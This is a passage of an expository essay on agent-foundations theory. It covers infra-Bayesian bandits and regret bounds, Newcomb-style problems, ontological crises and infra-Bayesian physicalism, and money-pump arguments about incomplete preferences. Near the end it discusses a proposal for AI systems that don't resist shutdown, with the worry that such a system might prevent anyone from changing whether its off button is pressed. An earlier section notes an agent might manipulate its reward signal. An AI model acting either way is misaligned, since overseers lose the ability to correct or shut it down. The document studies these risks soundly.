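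The stricter standard, low regret against the best action in hindsight, becomes unattainable when each round is an episode of several steps. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of such problems in which this regret grows exponentially with episode length. Comparing the learner with the best guarantee avoids this result.

Hindsight is also a questionable standard when the environment reacts to the agent. It measures a fixed arm by what that arm would have earned against the moves nature actually made, but nature might have moved differently if the agent had played that arm every time.

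### The robust bandit game

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis, first studied this kind of learning as a game against an adversary. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, use the newer name, robust bandits. The learner knows the available arms, the possible outcomes, the reward for each combination and a list of hypotheses. The adversary secretly picks one hypothesis as the true one. Each round then has four steps:

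1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis gives for that arm.
3. Chance draws an outcome from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward for that arm and outcome.

The adversary can change its choice every round and take the whole history into account.

For example, let an arm be a number x from −1 to 1, and let an outcome be a point (a, b) in a disc of radius 1, with reward a. The average outcome satisfies a + b = x under the first hypothesis and a + b = −x under the second. The adversary may choose any distribution over outcomes whose average satisfies the relevant equation.

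| Arm | Guaranteed reward if a + b = x | Guaranteed reward if a + b = −x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |

The learner can play arm 1 for a while and average the outcomes. If a + b averages about 1, the first hypothesis is true and the learner should stay. If it averages about −1, the learner should switch to arm −1. The adversary can still move the average reward on the correct arm anywhere between 0 and 1, but the learner only has to learn the equation, not predict that average, because the equation determines the guarantee.

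### How many rounds learning takes

Kosoy's thesis gives a learner whose regret is of order √T for a large class of hypotheses defined by linear equations like these. The average shortfall per round is of order 1/√T, so it becomes about ten times smaller when there are a hundred times as many rounds. No learner can improve on √T in general, because ordinary bandit problems with linear rewards are a special case, and regret of that order is unavoidable in them.

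Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to many other kinds of hypotheses. They define a coefficient that roughly measures how much reward a learner must risk on hypotheses it can't yet tell apart. If the coefficient shrinks fast enough as the learner's estimates improve, and good enough estimates are possible, regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks too slowly, no learner can achieve this.

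Their learner gets its estimates from a betting market, an idea inspired partly by work on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions keep falling outside that hypothesis's credal set. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can keep profiting forever, because its wealth cannot exceed that total.

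Another bettor profits whenever the market predicts too much reward. Suppose that under the true hypothesis an arm pays at least 0.7, and it actually pays 0.8 every time. If the market kept predicting 0.9, its predictions would be consistent with the hypothesis, but the learner would overestimate what the arm pays.

For reinforcement learning in which nature picks from a credal set at every step, this method gives regret of order √T over T episodes. The best earlier bound was of order T^(2/3). Ignoring other factors, this lowers the bound over a million episodes from 10,000 to 1,000. But Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

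In all these results, the agent starts afresh each round or episode, so a mistake does only limited harm. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a case where the agent can't start afresh. In one environment, the first move sends the agent to heaven or hell forever, and in another the same two moves have the opposite effects. No policy has low regret in both. Credal sets don't help, because the agent has to make the irreversible choice before it has any evidence.

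### How much computation learning takes

Kosoy defended partial hypotheses by arguing that an agent can't compute with an exact description of the world. But the agent may not be able to compute with a partial hypothesis either.

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for one case. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome, as in the disc example. The solutions of the equations must also reach some distance into the ball of outcomes, not just touch its edge. The learner has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and its running time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem.

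A simpler version of their learner shows how this works. It keeps a guess about which average outcomes are possible for each arm. The guess starts small, which makes the arms look better than they are, since a smaller set of outcomes has a less bad worst case. The learner then proceeds in blocks of n rounds:

1. It finds the arm with the best worst case according to its guess. If the guess allows no outcome at all for some arm, it picks that arm instead.
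2. It plays the arm n times and averages the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the guess, it enlarges the guess to include it. Otherwise, it leaves the guess alone.

If the average lies inside the guess, the arm did about as well as the learner expected, and the learner expected at least about V. The learner loses about 1/√n per round to random noise in the average. If the average lies outside the guess, the learner may have lost up to about n over the block. But each enlargement increases the volume of the guess by a constant factor, so only about log n enlargements can occur.

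Ignoring logarithms, total regret is therefore about n + T/√n. The best block length is T^(2/3), which makes regret of order T^(2/3). The faster learner checks after every round instead of at the end of each block, and abandons the arm as soon as the evidence against its guess is strong enough. Kosoy and Pathak credit an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, with this improvement, which reduces regret to order √T.

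Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The problem is NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in other dimensions) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general shape with flat faces, or if the equations contain products of three unknowns instead of two. The simplex case is a serious restriction, because outcomes naturally form a simplex when a round has finitely many possible results and the average outcome lists their probabilities.

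Even planning is hard in these cases, since an agent that already knew the true hypothesis would still have trouble finding the arm with the best guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy and learning is hard, so an agent with a fast planner could still struggle to learn. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, and the problems an agent actually meets may be easier. But nobody has yet shown that the hypotheses an agent would need in a complicated world are tractable.

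### A working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe in a 2026 workshop paper as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many a-measures, but only those at its corners can affect the agent's choices, so the agent stores only those. Updating never creates new corners. The agent can combine beliefs by averaging them with weights, as a Bayesian would, or by putting them in one set without weights. At each step it follows the policy with the best worst case from a finite list.

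Giving the agent a single a-measure should make it an ordinary Bayesian. In a check on four bandit problems, its behaviour matched a Bayesian agent's exactly.

Their main learning experiment is a "trap bandit" with two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents have probabilities for which arm is which and for whether the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent has them only for which arm is which. Regret here means the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world, not from a guarantee.

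| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. Pulling the trapped arm is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than pulling the other arm. In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once, while the Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it more than 60 times.

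Aryal and colleagues chose that prior, and it is about as wrong as it could be. On the same figures, a Bayesian avoids the higher-reward arm whenever 0.7 − 10r is less than 0.3, where r is its probability that the world is risky, so any r above 4% is enough. The experiment therefore shows an advantage only over Bayesians who are nearly sure there is no trap.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically played the worse-paying arm in 99 of the 100 rounds, losing 0.4 each time. It couldn't discover its mistake by playing that arm, which behaves identically in safe and risky worlds. It would have had to try the other arm many times, which an agent that always follows its current worst case won't do. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds remain linear in the number of rounds. Their agent therefore lacks the √T guarantees that the theory offers in other settings.

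The tests also leave out most of what makes the theory attractive. They are stateless, meaning that the agent's actions don't change the situation it faces next, and they involve few outcomes and hypotheses. The true world is always among the Bayesian's hypotheses, so the trap bandit tests a bad prior rather than a missing hypothesis. It does show that the update rule can run on a computer, and how much reward an agent can lose by being cautious.

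### Newcomb's problem

Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which the environment responds to the agent's policy. A transparent box contains $1. An opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
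|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $10 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $11 | $1 |

Taking both boxes always adds $1 to whatever is in the opaque box, so causal decision theory recommends it. But if the predictor is right with probability α, an agent whose policy is to take one box expects $10α, while one whose policy is to take both expects $10(1 − α) + $1. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when α is above 0.55. At 90% accuracy, the expected payoffs are $9 for one box and $2 for both. The infra-Bayesian agent took one box above the threshold and both below it.

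It could do so because it compares whole policies, each with its own probabilities for what the boxes contain. The maximin rule plays no part, since the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. A Bayesian whose beliefs depended on its policy in the same way would choose the same boxes. A causal decision theorist would object to making those beliefs depend on the policy, because the choice can't change what is already in the box.

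Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* shows how an agent could learn to take one box over repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, Omega is a perfect predictor and begins each round by predicting the agent's action. The agent assigns no probabilities to the possible predictions. If the agent then acts against the prediction, the history is contradictory, and the theory drops that history's probability and counts it as zero loss.

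A false prediction counts as no loss, so Murphy, who picks the worst case, gains nothing by choosing one. The agent's worst case is therefore the large prize if it takes one box and only the small prize if it takes both. To keep its regret low, an agent with this hypothesis on its list must learn to take one box.

The same method recommends refusing a blackmailer who exploits evidential decision theory. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1 million of damage. The blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or if there are termites and the owner won't pay. After a letter arrives, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends it. But an owner whose policy is to pay gets the letter whenever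 there are no termites, and so loses $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for an owner whose policy is to refuse.

The method works only if the problem satisfies a condition called pseudocausality. The condition fails, roughly, when a worse policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the worse policy. Murphy can then predict that an agent with the best policy has the worse one and treat it accordingly, and nothing the agent does will contradict that prediction.

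This happens in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Omega puts $1 million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that would do so should get the million, but Murphy can have Omega predict that it would take both. The box is then empty, so the agent's response to a full box is never tested. Taking only the full box and taking both therefore have the same worst case, $1,000, and the agent has no reason to prefer the better policy.

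Occasional mistakes by Omega remove the problem. Suppose it fills the box 1% of the time even when it predicts that the agent would take both. Each round, the agent then has a 1% chance of seeing a full box, taking only that box and contradicting the false prediction. If Murphy repeats that prediction for 500 rounds, the probability of a history without a contradiction falls to 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Histories with a contradiction count as no loss, so over enough rounds the better policy also has the better worst case.

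## What happens to values when the agent's picture of the world changes?

The agents in these results value only histories of their own actions and observations. People also care about things they will never observe, and they describe those things in terms of some theory about what exists. If they replace that theory, values stated in its terms may no longer apply to anything.

An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used the term "ontological crisis" for the problem that arises when an agent replaces its ontology but its utility function is defined only on the old one. In his example, an agent has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. It learned classical physics, so its utility function depends on how the atoms in the region move. The agent then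 switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so its utility function assigns no number to any state in the new model.

The agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its sensor readings, since its sensors stay the same whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want an agent to change the world in certain ways. A reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes, and the agent might learn to manipulate it.

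### Translating the old values

De Blanc's proposal is to translate each new state into old ones. A map φ gives every new state s a probability distribution over old states t, and the new utility is the average of the old:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U_old(t)

He chooses φ, along with a second map in the other direction, so that each model can imitate the other as closely as possible. To predict an action's result in the new model, we should be able to translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The two models should also predict similar observations.

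He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table gives the best map that De Blanc's program found in ten runs. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the second cell from the left.

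| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation gives the obvious answer for the original goal, but for the other goal it makes the middle cell half as good as the second. That would be wrong for an agent that wanted to be exactly one step from the left end, and the structure of the two models doesn't show what the agent wanted.

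De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It requires models that have finitely many states and share the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. He hoped mainly to get others to work on the problem.

### Do everyday terms escape?

Someone who wants a warm room doesn't seem to face a crisis when she learns quantum mechanics. She never defined warmth by the motion of atoms, so her goal doesn't depend on whether atoms exist.

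An agent with a reductive utility function can't avoid the problem this way. Its utility function needs a way to pick out beauty and consciousness from physical configurations, which *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, by Demski, calls a beauty-detector and a consciousness-detector. When the agent adopts a new theory of physics, the configurations are different, so someone has to rebuild the detectors.

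If values attach to events, "the room is warm" can have its own desirability, just as any event about particles can. The agent still has to recognise warm rooms, but this is now a matter of belief, so the agent can be uncertain whether a room is warm and use evidence to improve its judgement.

Suppose an agent values a warm room at 10 and a cold one at 2, and believes the room is warm with probability 0.75 given some quantum description Q. If Q matters to the agent only because of what it implies about warmth, then Q is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. This is De Blanc's formula with the agent's own conditional probabilities in place of his map. Both calculations assume that the new theory introduces nothing else the agent cares about.

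### When a new distinction matters

Sometimes it does. Suppose a traveller gives "I arrive on Mars" a desirability of 6. She then learns that there are two ways she might get there. With probability 0.25, given that she arrives, a machine will scan her body, destroy it and build an exact copy on Mars. With probability 0.75, a ship will carry her. If arriving is still worth 6, the averaging equation requires

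0.25 × V(scanner) + 0.75 × V(ship) = 6

| What she thinks of the scanner | V(scanner) | V(ship) |
|---|---|---|
| as good as the ship | 6 | 6 |
| worth nothing | 0 | 8 |
| a terrible way to die | −12 | 12 |
| better than the ship | 12 | 4 |

The equation rules out valuing the scanner at 0 and the ship at 6, but it gives no reason to choose one row over another. It doesn't fix her new probabilities either. If the two ways were equally likely and the scanner were worth 0, the ship would be worth 12.

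She may also deny that arriving is still worth 6. Perhaps she had always pictured a ship, so the ship is worth 6 and the scanner 0, which lowers the value of arriving to 4.5. The averaging equation allows this because it applies only to values held at one time. A version of the martingale condition for values would only forbid her from expecting the drop in advance, which she didn't, because she had never thought of the scanner.

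De Blanc's temperature example is harder still. Quantum theory casts doubt on whether "the atoms here have a certain average speed" has a clear meaning, rather than dividing it into more specific events. In that case, there may be no old value for the average of the new values to equal.

Kosoy wants a rule for how values should change in such cases, and thinks that without one, the Jeffrey–Bolker theory "only offers some hint of a solution at best". One could reply that a theory of coherence shouldn't determine whether the traveller ought to fear the scanner, just as the probability axioms don't determine the chance of rain. That is a fair reply, but the traveller still has to decide whether to step into the machine.

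### Valuing computations

Kosoy's alternative, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), keeps the utility function but applies it to computations. A universe made of classical particles could run the same program as one made of quantum fields. An agent that cares only about which programs run and what they output can therefore keep its utility function when its theory of physics changes.

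A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about two things:

- The physical state of the universe, x. Each hypothesis can describe physical states in its own terms.
- The outputs of programs, y. This is an assignment of an output to every program on a fixed list. Only one assignment is right, but the agent can't run every program to find out which.

The belief can link the two. For example, if someone runs a program and displays the result, what appears on the screen depends on the program's output.

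Kosoy and Appel considered assigning values to physical states and having each hypothesis include a translation into the agent's terms. They rejected this because it makes some absurd hypotheses look simple. Once a hypothesis defines "paperclip", adding that a basic constant of physics will double if all the paperclips are red makes it only slightly more complex. An agent that favours simple hypotheses would take this possibility far too seriously.

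An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs a universe runs. For example, a toy universe might have one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one screen, which is red or green. The agent has no probabilities for the output. The universe is running the program if the screen's color would differ depending on the output.

| How the screen works | Chance of red if the output is 0 | Chance of red if the output is 1 | Highest probability that the program isn't running |
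|---|---|---|---|
| picks a colour at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| shows red for 0 and green for 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| shows the output 70% of the time, otherwise picks at random | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

The last column shows how much the two distributions overlap. In the third row, red and green each have a chance of at least 0.15 whatever the output is, so the overlap is 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that the overlap gives the right figure for any universe with one program and two possible outputs.

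The method works only if the agent is uncertain in this way about the output. If the agent had a single probability distribution over everything, the bridge transform would imply that nearly every program is always running. In Kosoy's example, the universe always counts as running 2 + 2.

The bridge transform turns a belief about pairs (y, x) into a belief about triples (y, α, x), where α is the set of assignments of outputs to programs that the physical facts leave open. A program is running if every assignment in α gives it the same output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* illustrates this with a program that computes 7 × 9. If α left the answer open, nobody could ever have entered the multiplication into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

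The new belief contains every distribution over triples that passes two tests:

1. The assignment y is always in α.
2. Replace each y with any other assignment, following any rule you like. Discard the cases where the replacement isn't in α, and then ignore α. The original belief must allow what remains.

Suppose the screen's colour always shows the program's output, the output is 0 and the screen is red. If α were {0, 1}, we could replace 0 with 1, which would give an output of 1 and a red screen. The original belief rules out that combination, so α must be {0}, and the program is running. If the screen's colour is random instead, the original belief allows that combination, so α can be {0, 1}.

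The agent is also a program, which takes past observations and actions as input and outputs its next action, so it locates itself in the universe by the same method. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Kosoy gave the example of a red room. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if the state of the physical world depends on which hand the agent would raise on seeing one.

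Utility is then a function of y and α. A selfish agent can value having its own program run on pleasant inputs. An agent that wants paperclips needs a model of physics in which it can define them, and it values having computations run that simulate a world full of them.

### The monotonicity principle

When the screen's colour is random, we would like to conclude that the program isn't running. But the second test also allows α to be {0}, because replacing 0 with 1 gives an assignment outside α, which the test ignores. An agent can therefore be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't.

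Kosoy explains informally that any description of the universe might be a rough summary of a finer one, in which more programs run. Even a complete theory of quantum fields wouldn't rule out something smaller, and for all the agent knows, those smaller things encode a great many suffering people.

This has a strange effect on an agent that judges its options by the worst case. Suppose it can choose whether the screen shows the program's output or random colours. Getting what it wants is worth 1, and not getting it is worth 0.

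| Choice | Worst case if it wants the program to run | Worst case if it wants the program not to run |
|---|---|---|
| screen shows the output | 1 | 0 |
| screen picks at random | 0 | 0 |

An agent that wants the program to run makes the screen show the output, but an agent that wants it not to run has no reason to do anything, because in the worst case the program is running anyway. Kosoy and Appel conclude that we might as well require that utility never fall when more programs run. They call this requirement the monotonicity principle, and prove that any utility function that violates it gives every option the same value as some function that obeys it.

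Suppose a selfish agent can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The principle lets it prefer red to green, but it must value having both experiences at least as much as having either one, and either one at least as much as neither. So death is the worst thing that can happen to a selfish agent, and extra copies of the agent never make things worse. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and creating another, isolated world is never bad, however miserable its inhabitants are.

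Most people would reject this, since they can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel thought so too, and suggested four responses, roughly in order of plausibility:

- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Evolution had no need to make us think of our minds as ordinary parts of the universe.
- Something is wrong with the theory.
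- Nobody can be certain that death is the end, so a preference for death over suffering may really be a hope for something better afterwards.
- The principle is correct, and we should accept its consequences.

The third response suits a person in pain better than someone who thinks it would be wrong to create a world of misery. Kosoy and Appel say that similar reasoning covers unselfish agents, but it requires the second person to believe that something better might exist if nobody created that world, and that may not be why this person objects. Reviewing the theory a year later, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to it. Every solution she knew required biting a "strange philosophical bullet".

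She later found a way to remove the principle, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presented it in 2025. The new version, the conservative bridge transform, starts from the possibilities in which as little as possible is running. When the screen picks its colour at random, the transform implies that the program isn't running. The bottom right entry in the table becomes 1, so the agent that dislikes the program has a reason to choose that option. Selfish agents also gain more freedom in what they care about, since under the original theory's utility functions, an agent with several copies cared only about the one that was best off.

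Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021, but expected it to harm learning, because it conflicts with the idea that a more precise belief should only remove possibilities. The conservative transform still has this conflict. Suppose the physical universe is a single blank screen and the agent knows nothing about the program's output. The transform then implies that the program certainly isn't running. If the agent narrows its belief to an output of 0, the transform implies that the program certainly is running, which the earlier belief had excluded.

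The second verdict makes some sense, since on this theory nothing can settle a program's output unless the program runs somewhere. The first looks overconfident, because knowing nothing about how physics and computation are connected is a poor reason to be sure that they aren't. An agent whose picture of the world keeps getting more detailed could act on such a verdict and later have to reverse it.

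### What each approach assumes

| What has value | What the agent needs when its physics changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| its observations | nothing new | it can't care about what it never observes |
| states of the old theory | a translation of new states into old ones | no general method for finding one |
| events | desirabilities for any new distinctions that matter | coherence doesn't determine them |
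| computations | beliefs about how the new physics depends on programs | it must accept that only computation matters |

Only the last approach gives the agent a utility function that can stay the same through any change in physics and still cover things it never observes. This requires the agent to treat a simulation of a thing as equal to the thing itself. It can't want chairs if the universe is classical and sofas if it is quantum. It also can't prefer two identical happy lives to one, because either the universe runs a program on a given input or it doesn't.

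Kosoy welcomes some of this. She asks whether a computer that performs every step twice, to guard against errors, contains two copies of the mind it runs, and whether thicker wires would change the number of copies. If there is no good answer, it may be a mistake to care about the number of copies. Someone can still think that saving two people is better than saving one, as long as the two aren't identical in every experience.

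The agent must also choose the right programs. If it defines paperclips by a classical simulation, it isn't obvious that real paperclips in a quantum universe run any part of that simulation. A coarser program might fit both kinds of physics, but finding one looks much like De Blanc's original problem of translation, although the agent would have to solve it only once instead of every time its theory of physics changed.

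No one has shown that physicalist agents learn well, either. Kosoy and Appel didn't prove any regret bounds for them in 2021, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* names this as the theory's biggest remaining gap. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to a case like De Blanc's, describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative". Kosoy's own theory therefore doesn't yet meet the demand she makes of Demski, to prove that his agents behave well.

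Kosoy is right that an agent can face an ontological crisis without giving up its utility function. But the worlds in that function's domain are now facts about programs rather than physical configurations, so her solution also abandons the first claim of reductive utility.

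## Do exploitation arguments demand complete preferences and exact probabilities?

Many writers on AI safety think that an agent, whatever it values, will follow dominated strategies unless it ranks all its options in a single order and weighs them by exact probabilities. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. These writers often cite "coherence theorems" for their claim. Thornley (2023) reviewed the cited results in *There are no coherence theorems* and found that none establishes it.

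The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker are representation theorems, which don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest to deriving expected utility maximisation from avoiding losses. It implies that a policy that no other policy dominates must maximise expected utility for some probability distribution, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

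Attaching values to events doesn't by itself expose an agent to a sure loss, because any agent that satisfies Bolker's axioms ranks events as if it had a utility function on some space of points. The threat of exploitation matters more for agents that can't compare every pair of options or that lack exact probabilities.

### Indifference and having no preference

An agent that has to choose will choose something, even if its preferences are incomplete. It may choose arbitrarily either because it is indifferent between the options or because its preferences don't rank them. We can tell which by slightly improving one option, since an indifferent agent would then prefer that one.

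Suppose you can have either of two pots, each containing ten dollar bills. If someone adds an eleventh bill to one pot, you will want that pot, so you were indifferent before. Now suppose you are choosing between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If someone adds a dollar to the egg, you may still prefer neither. You can't be indifferent between the album and the egg both with and without the dollar, because then the egg alone would be as good as the egg plus a dollar. Thornley says that you have a preferential gap between the egg and the album, meaning that you don't find either one at least as good as the other.

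In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends all the axioms of expected utility theory, Gustafsson includes this test in his definition of a gap. Without the test, the distinction between ties and gaps would have no practical importance, because an agent that relabelled all its ties as gaps would be no easier to exploit.

### From the egg to the egg minus a dollar

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps. You own the egg, and you know that a dealer will make two offers:

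1. You can swap the egg for the album.
2. If you do, you can then swap the album for the egg, for a fee of a dollar.

You have no preference between the egg and the album, so you may accept the first offer. You also have no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so you may accept the second. You then have the egg again and a dollar less.

Your preferences don't force you to do this, since you could refuse either swap. The dealer may also end up just exchanging an album for an egg.

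Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down, which removes even the possibility of loss. If you gave up the egg for the album, you would then refuse to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. This doesn't go against your preferences, because you don't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

The policy will also never require you to act against your preferences, if you know all the offers in advance, can predict your own later choices, and have transitive strict preferences. Suppose it did. It would have ruled out the better of two options because that option was worse than something you had turned down. By transitivity, the other option would also be worse than what you turned down. So you would have given up something better than both options. But you would have foreseen this and kept what you had. If you didn't know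 about the offers, Thornley blames the loss on your ignorance rather than your preferences.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) extends the reply to decisions that involve chance. Petersen's agent compares whole plans. When it has to choose, it considers the plans that are acceptable at that point and picks any that wasn't worse than another of them earlier on. Petersen proves that if an agent follows this rule and reasons backwards from its later choices, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof covers agents that value events, because it uses Richard Bradley's extension of Jeffrey's theory, which represents an agent with a set of pairs of probability and desirability functions.

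### Should a past refusal count?

Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. If it is true, the egg you gave away is a sunk cost, and nothing is wrong with swapping the album for the egg minus a dollar. The mistake must have been the first swap, which a cautious agent would refuse because it could leave you worse off than keeping the egg but not better off.

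This caution protects you from Chang's pump, but Gustafsson constructs another pump that exploits it. You own the egg, and the dealer makes you up to four offers, stopping as soon as you accept one. If you refuse them all, you keep the egg for free.

| Offer | What you have if you accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | the egg, with $1 less |
| 2 | the egg, with $2 less |
| 3 | the album |
| 4 | the album, with $1 less |

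A cautious agent reasons backwards:

- At offer 4, it has no preference between the egg and the album minus a dollar, so it might choose either.
- At offer 3, refusing could therefore leave it with the album minus a dollar, which is worse than the album. It couldn't lead to anything better than the album, so the agent would accept.
- At offer 2, the choice is between the egg minus $2 and the album it would take next. It has no preference, so it might choose either.
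- At offer 1, refusing could leave it with the egg minus $2 and couldn't lead to anything better than the egg minus $1. It therefore accepts, and pays a dollar for an egg it already owned.

Here the agent's preferences and caution leave it no alternative, but Thornley's policy stops this pump too. Refusing offer 1 is safe under the policy because an agent that had refused the album at offer 3 wouldn't accept the album minus $1 at offer 4, and one that had refused the egg minus $1 wouldn't later accept the egg minus $2.

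So the pump works only against agents that obey separability. Gustafsson later argues against "resolute" agents, which stick to their plans, but Thornley's policy requires less than resolute choice often does, because the agent never has to choose something it likes less. Gustafsson is also asking what rationality requires, while Thornley is asking how capable agents will behave. Even if past refusals give an agent no reason to keep the album, an agent that takes them into account won't lose the dollar.

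### Would such an agent act as if its preferences were complete?

John Wentworth once saw nothing wrong with an agent that would never swap an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. He changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, which claims that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. In a discussion with Petersen, he objected instead that an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan.

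*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* had already addressed a similar worry with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still chose its direction arbitrarily. In reply to Wentworth, Petersen adds that an agent choosing between two options it can't compare might choose differently if it faced the same choice again, so its first choice doesn't reveal a preference.

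Wentworth is right about any single run. Suppose a finite set of utility functions represents the agent, so that it prefers one plan to another only if every function ranks the first higher. If the agent can randomise between plans, any plan that isn't worse than another maximises some weighted average of these functions. An observer who saw only a single run therefore couldn't distinguish the agent from an expected utility maximiser.

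But the agent's preferences don't determine the weights. One copy of the agent might choose the album over the egg plus a dollar, while another chooses the plain egg over the album. No complete and transitive ranking fits both choices, because it would have to put the plain egg at least as high as the egg plus a dollar.

Some gaps do close when the agent meets offers it had never thought of. If it has kept the album rather than take the egg plus a dollar, and someone then unexpectedly offers it the plain egg, it must refuse, just as if it preferred the album. Petersen proves that this effect is limited. Suppose the options fall into groups such that the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none from different groups. Then however many offers arrive, the agent can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups.

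The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using gaps in preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being switched off. Such a system would have no preference between outcomes that differ in when someone presses its off button. Wentworth worries that it would decide at the start whether the button gets pressed and then stop anyone from changing that. Petersen agrees that gaps alone wouldn't prevent this, and relies on further conditions in Thornley's proposal to do so.

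### A cost of keeping gaps

Gaps in your preferences also cause trouble with gambles. Suppose you judge prizes by money and by sentiment, and prefer one prize to another only if it is better on both counts. The egg scores 3 for money and 0 for sentiment, the album scores 0 and 3, and your grandfather's watch scores 1 and 1. A coin toss between the egg and the album averages 1.5 on both counts, so if you value gambles at their averages, you prefer the toss to the watch. Yet the toss will give you either the egg or the album, and you don't prefer either of them to the watch.

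This violates negative dominance, the principle that if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) gives a series of proofs that, if the range of options is rich enough, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both negative dominance and the independence axiom.

You might also pay a dollar to swap the watch for the toss, win the egg, and then trade it back for the watch, leaving you a dollar poorer. Under Thornley's policy, you would keep the egg and avoid this loss, but you would still have paid for a gamble with no prize you prefer to what you had.

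### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga presented a similar challenge to agents without exact probabilities in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think that evidence like this supports only a range of probabilities, such as 0.1 to 0.8, that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent always has an exact probability.

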